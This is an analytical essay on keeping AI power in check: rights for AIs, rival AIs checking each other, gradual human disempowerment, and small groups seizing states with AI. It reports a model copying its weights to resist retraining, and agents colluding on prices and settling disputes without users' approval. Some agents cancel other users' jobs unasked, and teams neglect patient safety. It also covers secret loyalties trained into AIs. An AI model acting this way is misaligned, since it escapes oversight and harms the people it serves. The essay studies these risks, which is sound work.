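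Sekatskaya takes some of her evidence from a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model. She reports that in one setting the model tried to copy its weights out of the company's reach 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. This is good evidence that a model may resist attempts to change its values, but it doesn't show that legal rights would have prevented that resistance. The reasoning she quotes from the model is about losing its values, which a ban on deletion alone would not protect. She would also forbid people to alter an advanced AI without its consent, but then they couldn't correct one whose training had gone wrong.

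Copying raises a further problem, because a million copies of one AI might each claim the right to exist and to own the computer it ran on. This could transfer a large part of the economy to AIs without any trade. Sekatskaya leaves how to count AIs to public debate. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy themselves freely, which is the safer answer.

Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a superintelligence might keep its side of the contract even after it no longer feared deletion. It might have come to care about people and not want to lose that concern. It would have learned from human culture, so it would probably share some human interests. It would also need power grids and chip factories that people run, and a war would put these at risk. The last reason is the strongest, but it would weaken as robots took over that work.

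She accepts that the contract can't guarantee peace. Her argument against control also counts against the contract, because a superintelligence that could outwit its controllers could presumably outwit human judges and police too. She answers that there would be several superintelligences, and that the others would join with people to stop any one of them from taking over. The contract would then depend on the AIs being too evenly matched for one to defeat the rest, and on whether they kept seeing people as partners worth protecting.

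## The case for dividing power among many AIs and institutions

Sekatskaya expects several superintelligences to keep each other in check. Constitutional thinkers have relied on rivals in this way for centuries, on the principle that nobody should hold enough power to rule alone. Applied to AI, this principle forbids a singleton, however kind, and also a company or government that commands a superintelligence and cannot be stopped. Dividing power has one clear advantage over hoping for a benevolent AI, because a capable rival is the kind of external check that Pettit asks for.

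### How rivals check each other

Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), thought that everyone with power tends to abuse it, and that "power must be used to check power." He distinguished the power to make laws, the power to deal with foreign nations, and the power to enforce and interpret the law. Liberty Fund's *Montesquieu and the Separation of Powers* explains that under despotism, one person directs everything by will and caprice, and nothing can check him.

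James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution, explained how the checking works in *Federalist 51*, an essay of February 1788 (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2023). Officials in each branch of government need to be independent of the other branches, especially for their pay. They also need legal means of resisting the other branches and a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Suppose a president wants to close a newspaper. He needs money from the legislature and a court that will uphold the order. Even legislators who dislike the newspaper will resist if they think he is taking over their power to make law, and their resistance helps protect the newspaper.

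Madison thought the branches of government had to check each other because officials are not angels. A government of angels, he wrote in a passage reproduced by the National Constitution Center, would need no controls. People trying to build a friendly superintelligence are in effect trying to build an angel, and Madison's method is for those who doubt they will succeed. But Madison considered dependence on the people the primary control on government, and rivalry between the branches an extra precaution. Voters chose, directly or indirectly, who filled every branch. A group of AIs that checked each other but did not depend on people would lack that primary control.

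### Ostrom's overlapping centres

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation. She found that many did well under *polycentric governance*, in which several decision-making bodies have overlapping responsibilities and make some of their own rules. For example, village water committees, a district association and a regional court might share authority over a river. If one village's committee is corrupt, farmers there can turn to the association or the court.

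*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) summarises her laboratory experiments on shared resources. Groups achieved 37% of the possible return when they could not communicate, and 97–100% when they could talk repeatedly and set their own penalties. People also obeyed rules they had made themselves better than identical rules imposed on them. In a 2025 replication by Dante, five AI agents reached 100% when penalties backed their agreements, but failed when they could only talk.

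*Polycentric* oversight of AI would work similarly. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes dividing oversight among developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators, courts, professional bodies and the public. A Japanese proposal describes people and AIs as parts of one ecosystem. Ostrom's farmers, however, were roughly equal and could see whether a neighbour had opened a sluice at night. People might not be able to see when a superintelligence breaks the rules, so other AIs would have to do much of the watching.

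### AIs that audit other AIs

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, draw directly on Madison. They want governments to have AIs with their own explicit values, such as fairness and due process, to check the AIs of companies and of other branches of government. A labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine risk assessments made by an AI in the executive branch. Without such AIs, they write, a financial regulator would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch AI-assisted traders.

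*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats AI as a separate power to be balanced against states, companies and the public. It proposes that an AI's authority to make decisions should expire unless people renew it, as emergency powers do, and that states and citizens should have their own AI so they don't have to rely on companies. Expiry dates would do little if nobody could manage without the AI, because renewal would then be a formality. Giving states and citizens their own AI is the better idea, since they could use it to check other AIs.

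AgentCity is a much more detailed design. Ruan and Zhang wrote it for agents that belong to many different owners and trade with each other over the internet. Agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and people judge disputes:

1. An agent proposes a way of dividing up a shared job. If at least five agents sponsor it, the agents debate and vote, with one vote each.
2. An automatic check rejects any rule that breaks limits set by people.
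3. The rule becomes a *smart contract*, a program on a public blockchain that anyone can read and that enforces its own terms.
4. Software does the work within the contract and leaves a permanent record.
5. A panel of at least five people reviews suspicious cases. It can freeze an agent and fine its owner, who has paid a deposit.

People can read the contracts the agents produce, so they don't have to follow the agents' reasoning. The agents also cannot change the rules for judging their own performance. But a public text can hide loopholes, as tax laws sometimes do, and a superintelligence could presumably write a loophole that no human panel would find.

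Ruan and Zhang planned to test the design on 200 agents, 15% of them hostile, and halfway through to add a bloc of five that votes identically. The April 2026 version of their paper gives hypotheses but no results. They accept that small or occasional coalitions might escape detection, and that the system has no defence if most of the agents turn hostile and the human judges are corrupt.

### Weyl and the intelligence of groups

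Bostrom's definition of superintelligence excludes companies and the scientific community, but Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, would include them. In a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he argued that corporations, democracies and religions are already superintelligent because they can do things no individual can. His example was Japanese factories after the Second World War, where workers became better at improving their own part of the production process when they learned selected facts about the whole. He thinks separating AI from people makes it dangerous and less useful, because it loses the feedback that would keep it stable.

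Evans and colleagues agree that intelligence is social and expect it to grow "like a city" through billions of people and AIs working together. They cite their own research showing that some AI models solve hard problems by simulating a debate between different points of view.

If Weyl is right, the most productive way to build AI would also leave people with influence, because they would be working members of the group. But a group can be intelligent without including people. The simulated debates have no human participants, and a company staffed entirely by AIs would also be a cooperating group. Weyl gives good reasons to keep people involved, but he does not show that groups without them will fail.

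### How groups of AI agents behave

In a constitutional system, somebody has to notice an abuse and act on it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested whether teams of AI agents do this as well as a single agent. They asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 a patient on average, but the data made it impossible to do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders running on the same model.

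Over about 30 runs of each arrangement, most models' teams sacrificed far more patients to save money. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about 35 points lower for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6. For two weaker models, the gaps were only 1 and 5 points. But greater capability does not always make teams worse. When the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

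The main cause in the sepsis task was *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the finished software less often and were less likely to fix it when they found that it harmed patients. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less in the news task. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one coder in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's code.

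All the agents were Claude models with a shared goal, so the study does not show how rivals would behave. It still suggests that spreading oversight over many layers is risky, because those in each layer may assume that another layer has done the checking. The remedy fits Madison's scheme if the safety lead resembles a court, with a defined duty and the means to carry it out. But giving the safety lead the power to rewrite everyone else's work also concentrates power in a new place.

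*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied a situation closer to rivalry, in which each agent served a different user and the users shared something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. Across 77 scenarios and five models, the study compared these teams of agents with a single coordinator that served every user. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message each other.

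| Shared resource | What counts as success | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

In a fourth setting, a shared food order or booking, the coordinator honoured a user's special request about twice as often as teams of agents did. Part of the trouble was that many agents did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Some other companies' models intervened too much, often stopping or cutting back other users' jobs without asking. Better instructions raised the score of Opus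 5's clinic teams to 95%, above the coordinator's 84% across all the clinic scenarios, so divided control does not have to perform worse.

Paliskara and colleagues measured how well groups shared things, not how well they caught wrongdoing. Their coordinator also had no aims of its own, which Montesquieu would not assume about a ruler. The results are best read as an estimate of how much dividing power can reduce performance. On the computing budget, the coordinator scored 64 and the team 30. Assume the team can always be trusted. If a disloyal coordinator would produce nothing, people should prefer the coordinator if it is more than 47% likely to be loyal. If its disloyalty would make them lose 1,000 on the same scale, they should want to be about 97% sure of its loyalty. The case for dividing power therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst outcome would be.

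### Whether AIs would side with each other

Rival AIs protect people only if they don't join forces. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

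Anthropic also told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Across repeated runs, many agents sabotaged each other. In several runs with a newer model, Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to choose the best language, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. This was a sensible way to end the conflict, but the agents settled without their users' approval, whereas a lawyer needs a client's approval to settle a case.

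Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a real case of unauthorised coordination and reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will train agents for teamwork. That training could also make unwanted teamwork easier. Superintelligent AIs might also have more to offer each other than people could offer any of them.

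One reply is that a conspiracy needs everyone to keep quiet. If each of ten AIs had an independent 10% chance of reporting a plot, the chance that none of them would is about 35%. With thirty AIs, it is about 4%. But if all thirty were copies that reasoned alike, they might in effect make a single decision, and the chance that the plot stayed secret would be 90%. Variety among the AIs therefore matters more than their number, but there is little variety now. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Anderson recommends monitoring AIs with models from a different family.

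Varying what each AI sees can also help. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to spread their requests between two services. With two of the models, groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different number than when all nine received the same one. Giving identical agents different information makes them less likely to make the same choice, but it wouldn't correct a flaw in their shared values.

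People could also reward the first AI to report a plot, as competition authorities do with companies in a cartel. Suppose two AIs could seize everything, worth 100, and split it equally. If the plot had a 20% chance of success, each would expect to gain 10, so a reward of 11 would be enough. At a 90% chance, the reward would have to exceed 45, and an AI might doubt that people would ever deliver it. *Agentic AI, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and the Institutional Turn* (2026) summarises a framework called "Institutional AI", which relies on enforced outside rules instead of trust in an AI's motives. It would make plots less attractive if the enforcers had not joined them. All these replies work best while people and their institutions can still make a plot likely to fail.

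### Small states between great powers

Competition can also hurt people even if AIs do not collude. Anthropic expects some institutions to have no human members once agents beat people on speed or cost. If two investment firms had equally good AIs and one made a person approve every trade, it would lose business to the other. Montesquieu's courts never faced this pressure, because a faster court could not take their cases. A law that made both firms wait for human approval would remove the disadvantage, but countries also compete with one another, and so do the people who own the AIs.

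Even a stable balance of power between AIs might not protect people. Suppose two AIs each control 45% of the world's resources and people control 10%. If one AI took the people's share, it would hold 55% to the other's 45%, so the other would have a reason to defend them. But if the AIs agreed to take 5% each, both would hold 50%, and neither would have anything to fear from the deal.

Small states caught between rival powers have sometimes survived and sometimes been divided up. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent, since each preferred a weak neighbour to a strong one. Siam's own diplomacy and reforms also helped it stay independent, but by 1909 it had given up large territories to both empires. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves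 in stages between 1772 and 1795, partly to avoid fighting each other over it, and it did not return as a state until 1918.

People living among superintelligences could easily end up like Poland, which its neighbours partitioned. Siam was useful to its neighbours as a buffer only if they left its centre intact, whereas AIs could divide power stations, land and computer chips among themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrating AI nor spreading it widely is automatically safe, and that much depends on whether people can contest decisions. People would be safer if they controlled some of the strongest AIs themselves, through governments they could vote out, because the other powers would then have to bargain with them.

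## How people could lose power by no longer being needed

People could lose their influence over governments and companies without any use of force, if those institutions stopped needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this *gradual disempowerment* in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that it could happen even if no AI wants power or plots with other AIs. Employers, officials and customers would choose AI over people, one decision at a time, because it does the job better or for less money, until people have little say in how their society runs.

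People exert some influence deliberately, such as by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence that nobody designed, because large institutions can't run without them. A government that wants a strong army and a rich economy has to keep its people healthy and teach them to read, even if its leaders don't care about them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken both kinds of influence and that the loss could become permanent.

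### The economy, the state and culture

Most people's economic influence comes from their work. Workers can strike or leave, and how they spend their wages influences what companies make. If AI did nearly all work more cheaply, a strike would disrupt little. People without wages would also have less to spend, so companies would make more of what other buyers wanted. Comparative advantage might leave people with some work, but perhaps at wages too low to give them much influence.

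Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In Manila in 1986, soldiers refused to fire on crowds protecting rebel troops, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country. An army of obedient machines would have fired when ordered to. People don't have to be useful to the government to vote, but an election still needs someone to count the votes honestly and someone to remove a loser who won't leave.

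The need for people is less obvious in culture. Customs and beliefs have always needed living people to pass them on, which limits how harmful they can be. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the 1840s and have almost none today. If AIs wrote most of the stories and arguments and passed them to each other, a belief could spread widely even if it ruined the people who adopted it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which criticises most of the theory, accepts this point.

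| | How people influence it now | What would weaken if AI did the work | What could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Working, spending, owning | Strikes and wages | Income from property or benefits |
| State | Voting, paying taxes, serving as officials and soldiers | Refusing to pay or to obey | Votes and legal rights, if someone enforces them |
| Culture | Creating, passing on and choosing ideas | Creating and passing on | Choosing, while people have money to spend |

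A loss in one area can cause losses in the others. Suppose companies run by AI earn most of a country's income and want cheap land for data centres. They can pay for lobbying and advertising that their opponents, who have lost their wages, can't match. The law changes, food and housing become more expensive, and people have even less money for the next campaign. Meanwhile, the news and entertainment they see, much of it made by AI, may present all this as normal. Kulveit has noticed that people who accept the argument about one area often expect another to make up for the loss. They say that the state will redistribute the money, for example, or that public opinion will restrain the state. Each answer assumes that the other area still depends on people.

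People could start to lose influence while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AIs working alone. A newspaper whose reporters let an assistant choose the stories might publish faster than its rivals and drive them out of business. Its staff would all still be human, but its coverage would reflect their judgment less.

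### What oil states show

No government is funded mainly by AI yet, so the nearest evidence comes from governments funded mainly by oil. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years, but in 1640 he had to recall it because he couldn't pay for a war against the Scots. Parliament used the opportunity to demand limits on his power. With oil revenue, Charles could have paid his soldiers and continued to rule without Parliament.

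Political scientists call a country with that kind of income a *rentier state*, a term that the economist Hossein Mahdavy applied to Iran in 1970. A rent here is income that comes from owning something valuable and requires little work from the population. Because the government doesn't need to tax its citizens, it doesn't have to bargain with them.

Suppose taxes on wages and purchases bring in 80% of a government's revenue. If a quarter of the population refuses to pay, the government loses 20% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies came to pay nearly all taxes, and those on wages and purchases brought in only 4% of revenue, the same protest would cost the government 1% of its revenue.

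*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) applies the rentier state model to AI. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The model predicts that citizens of a rentier state will be weak, and they can be weak without being poor. When uprisings spread through the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He did not offer an elected parliament, so his subjects had no way to insist that the spending continue.

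The same problem affects the paper's remedy, a tax on AI use that legislators would pass before governments lost interest in their citizens. The tax could fund generous benefits, but it would make the government more like an oil state, so people would also need an enforceable right to the money.

Researchers disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income. But countries with oil might have been undemocratic for other reasons. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) therefore followed countries over long periods, some since 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen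 Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over oil income that had previously gone to foreign companies. This explanation is plausible and fits the theory, since oil can free a ruler from taxpayers only if the ruler gets the money. It also means that the evidence for the effect comes from a fairly short period.

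Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) tested part of the mechanism more directly, through an experiment in a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo that sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. People in those neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely than people in the others to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of its work. Taxing people seems to make them demand more of a say, but the experiment doesn't show that a government would stop listening to people if it stopped taxing them.

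Norway is the usual counterexample. It has been rich in oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. Norwegians had universal suffrage by 1913, more than half a century before the oil arrived, and they still pay high taxes. The state puts its oil income into a fund and limits how much of it politicians may spend each year. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large unearned income if they are there first. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens, who staff its hospitals, schools and army and produce most of its wealth. Institutions would face a much harder test in a state where AI did that work.

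### Hegel's master and bondsman

If people handed most work to AI, they would at first still be in charge of it. In *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel described how the party in charge can come to depend on the one it controls. Two people meet, and each wants the other to recognise him as a free being. They fight until one, afraid of dying, gives in and becomes the other's bondsman. Recognition from someone he treats as a thing is worth little to the master, and he now relies on the bondsman for everything he consumes. The bondsman learns skill and discipline through his work, and comes to see himself in the things he has made.

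Hegel was right that people who only consume the results of work can lose the ability to do it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before the centres adopted AI. Other things might have changed over the same months, so this evidence is only suggestive.

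If people can no longer do the work an AI does for them, they could end up with an off switch that nobody dares to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that backup systems and retained human expertise can make switching the AI off less disruptive. A hospital, for example, could keep some staff in practice and regularly rehearse a day without the AI.

Hegel's story is a poor guide in other ways. An AI might not want recognition or fear death, and it wouldn't need to discover itself through work to become powerful. In this passage, the bondsman gains self-understanding but not freedom.

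The comparison with Hegel's master also fits most people poorly, because they are the ones who do the work. Employers and governments depend on that work, so they treat people better than they otherwise might. Nobody replaces the bondsman in Hegel's story, but AI could replace workers. People could therefore lose influence both as masters who have forgotten how to do the work and as workers who are no longer needed.

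### Jobs and opinions so far

Call centres are a good place to look for early effects because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of jobs 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The total fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, the first such falls since at least 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs used to grow in step with other office jobs. Since the launch of ChatGPT, they have stalled or declined while other office work has kept growing. About half of the call-centre workers who change jobs in these countries go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. Only 10.8% of those who change jobs reach better-paid work in fields such as technical support and software.

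This evidence is about timing, and companies could have cut jobs for other reasons. Employment in the Philippine outsourcing industry, which is much broader than call centres, is still growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) puts its workforce at about 1.9 million in 2025. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggested to Fortune that AI may be making it easier to hire people abroad by reducing language barriers. If so, AI could destroy jobs in one country while creating them in another.

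Even if AI caused the whole decline, the effect so far would resemble earlier automation, in which workers lost one job and found another, often a worse one. Gradual disempowerment requires AI to take those other jobs too, which hasn't happened yet.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AIs and people could argue for policies in written conversations with members of the British public. The AIs moved opinions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and 6.9 for professional canvassers. In a separate test with real money, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity.

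The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and people mostly couldn't tell which they were hearing. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

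These people had agreed to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot. For some, the chatbot secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

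Secret persuasion had a smaller effect than open conversation partly because 40% of the people in the secret-persuasion group never had a conversation in which the topic came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Passing remarks also persuade people only weakly. On the broader measure, the average effect was 0.034 standard deviations. If people who never discussed the topic were unaffected, the effect on the others was about 0.057, a sixth of the 0.36 from one open conversation.

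Velez and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a chatbot could quietly change public opinion in a country about a chosen policy in a few weeks. The cultural part of gradual disempowerment is slower and can happen without deliberate persuasion. It concerns who writes the books, news and jokes that people grow up with, which neither experiment measured.

### What critics dispute

In *Gradual Empowerment?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" He points out that any individual would be helpless if the rest of society joined forces against them, yet this hardly ever happens. He doesn't expect American and Chinese AIs to collude against people either. He thinks AI will be cheap enough for many people to own and that checks and balances will continue.

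The main argument doesn't assume collusion, so Cowen's point about collusion doesn't answer it. Handloom weavers lost their bargaining power in the nineteenth century because mill owners each bought power looms for their own reasons, with no need to conspire. An individual worker's safety is also less reassuring than it looks. She is safe partly because employers and politicians need millions of others like her and can't easily mistreat her without alarming them. She would lose that protection if all of them stopped being useful at once.

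His question about control is harder to answer. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) examined 1,779 policy questions and found that, after accounting for the wishes of the rich and of interest groups, average citizens had little independent influence on what the US government did. If ordinary people have little influence now, they have less to lose. Other researchers have replied that average and rich Americans agree on most questions, so average citizens often get what they want anyway.

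Kulveit and colleagues need only show that institutions serve people better than they would if they didn't need people, not that they serve people well. A government that ignores most voters on tax policy may still build schools because it wants skilled workers. If people already have little deliberate influence over institutions, they depend even more on being needed.

Another objection is that people would see the danger and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of a gradual takeover for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption and that nobody will challenge the systems. This is a fair criticism of any account that treats the outcome as inevitable. But resistance is much more likely to work early, while strikes can still cause disruption.

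Some critics think loyal AI advisers would solve the problem. If everyone had an AI that understood politics, told the truth and worked only for them, it could warn them that they were losing influence and tell them how to keep it. Shareholders and voters would then refuse arrangements that were bad for them.

One of the paper's authors answers by imagining two rival groups, each with its own AI. The first asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible. The second asks for the same thing, but on condition that its people stay in charge. The first group wins because it has fewer restrictions, and its people are no longer in charge. Every adviser might see this coming and still be unable to prevent it, because competition between the groups causes it. Another reply is that advice can't create bargaining power, just as an excellent lawyer can do only so much for a client who has nothing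 the other side wants.

The advisers might instead help the two groups agree on a limit and check that both kept to it. One author is unsure about this, and thinks the disagreement depends on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. Nobody knows which will happen, but advisers would be most useful if people got them while their votes still counted and they still had property worth defending.

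*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most detailed case against the theory. It argues that people would stop earning wages, but somebody would still own the AIs and receive their earnings. If AIs earned their own money, governments could tax more than half of it. The owners would also decide what culture to pay for. The few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would have truthful AIs to warn them of any threat to their position, and strong reasons to listen. The essay therefore predicts that some people will stay powerful if AIs do what their makers intend. It roughly estimates that everyone losing power in this way is a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

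David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, doubts that ownership is such good protection. He gave the interviewer Robert Wiblin the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. They owned the land and had the political connections, but they mostly had no share in the huge new source of wealth that emerged. In 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to block most laws. This is a good example of losing influence without being conquered, but the aristocrats lost that influence to other people, and many of them stayed rich.

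The essay also suggests leaving the problem until it appears, since a gradual change gives people time to understand it and powerful AI could help them respond. That would make sense if people's ability to respond stayed the same while they waited, but on Kulveit's account they would be losing that ability. Norway settled who would control its government before it found oil, and citizens of countries that found oil first have had a much harder time.

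The essay is more convincing about the people at the top, who would have the means and the motive to protect themselves. But it accepts that governments could lose their reason to look after everyone else. Even on the essay's view, only a small number of owners and officials would keep their influence.

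## The objection that the real question is which people hold power

Some critics think "humanity versus AI" is the wrong way to describe the danger, because if AI left only a few owners and officials with any influence, most people would have lost power to other people. A landlord who uses software to choose tenants still decides who gets the flat. On this view, a far more capable AI would also extend the power of whoever owned it.

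Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) applies Pettit's idea of domination to the companies behind online advertising and social media. A man shopping for an engagement ring may hide his browsing so that targeted adverts don't spoil the surprise for his partner. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of a system he can't hold to account. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that an algorithm dominates nobody because it has no will of its own. Even so, a bank could dominate loan applicants through an algorithm if they couldn't challenge its decisions. This account fits present software well, but a superintelligence might have goals its owner never chose, in which case the AI itself, and not only its owner, could dominate people.

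### Whether talk of superintelligence serves the companies

In his essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), O'Sullivan calls predictions of superintelligence "a strategy for power". He thinks executives who warn that AI could end humanity make themselves look like the only people responsible enough to build it, which helps them raise money and avoid regulation. He also thinks the warnings distract from harm AI already does, such as harm to Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices set their routes and monitor their bathroom breaks. Carvalho makes a milder version of this complaint in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed AI's political and economic risks.

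The philosopher Shannon Vallor is more concerned with how such talk affects people's view of themselves. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she describes "superhuman" AI as an ideology that devalues human agency. She objects that solving problems faster doesn't make a system more than human if it lacks empathy and moral intelligence. AI can do much more now than when she wrote, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence already requires wisdom and social skills as well as speed. Her worry is still relevant because voters who thought an AI knew better about everything might stop trying to check the company that ran it.

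A warning can be true even if it benefits a company. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. O'Sullivan points out that researchers have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century. That used to be a strong reason for doubt, but it is much weaker now that METR has measured AI speeding up AI research. His theory also doesn't easily explain why people who take superintelligence seriously signed the Future of Life Institute's statement. They want to ban its development, which would ruin the companies' business plans.

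O'Sullivan's claim that the companies want to shape their own regulation is better supported, though a company can lobby for rules that suit it and still believe its own warnings. In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is today.

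His remedies don't depend on whether superintelligence is coming. He would give citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI, put some computing power under public or cooperative ownership, and require developers to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. He argues that people can decide whether the police should use software to predict crime without knowing how a neural network learns, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines.

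### How obedient AI could help a few people seize a state

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, expects superintelligence and still worries about which people will control it. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, an interview with Gultasli, he gives around a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, will happen within five years.

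Davidson's argument starts from the kind of refusal that helped to bring down Marcos in Manila. Soldiers have a duty to refuse illegal orders, and officials who doubt that a surveillance programme is lawful can question it and delay it. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers were slow to carry out their orders, and within three hours lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court later credited citizens who resisted and the reluctance of the soldiers and police. Davidson fears that leaders could replace such people with AIs built for "complete obedience".

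In 2025 Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought described three ways in which AI could help a small group take over a country:

- A head of state or company could replace staff with AIs that were loyal to one person.
- Developers could train a secret loyalty to themselves into AIs that the army and civil service later adopted.
- A group could have sole access to an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

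Sole access is more likely if AI improves mainly through better software. People can see a new data centre going up, but a company could improve its algorithms very quickly without outsiders noticing. Davidson thinks the company might also keep its best models for its own research instead of selling them. A few hundred or a few thousand people would then control the most powerful technology in the world, and most of the public might not know it existed.

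The argument is weaker where a coup needs people on the streets. AIs could replace intelligence analysts and planners well before robots could replace infantry, so an early plot would still need some soldiers to cooperate. Plotters inside a company would also face a government with its own AIs.

### Who could command Anthropic

Anthropic is a useful test case because its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows who can outvote whom. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the classes of stock.

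| Class | Who holds it | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% of the vote |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including directors the trust does not choose |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees | The election of most of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

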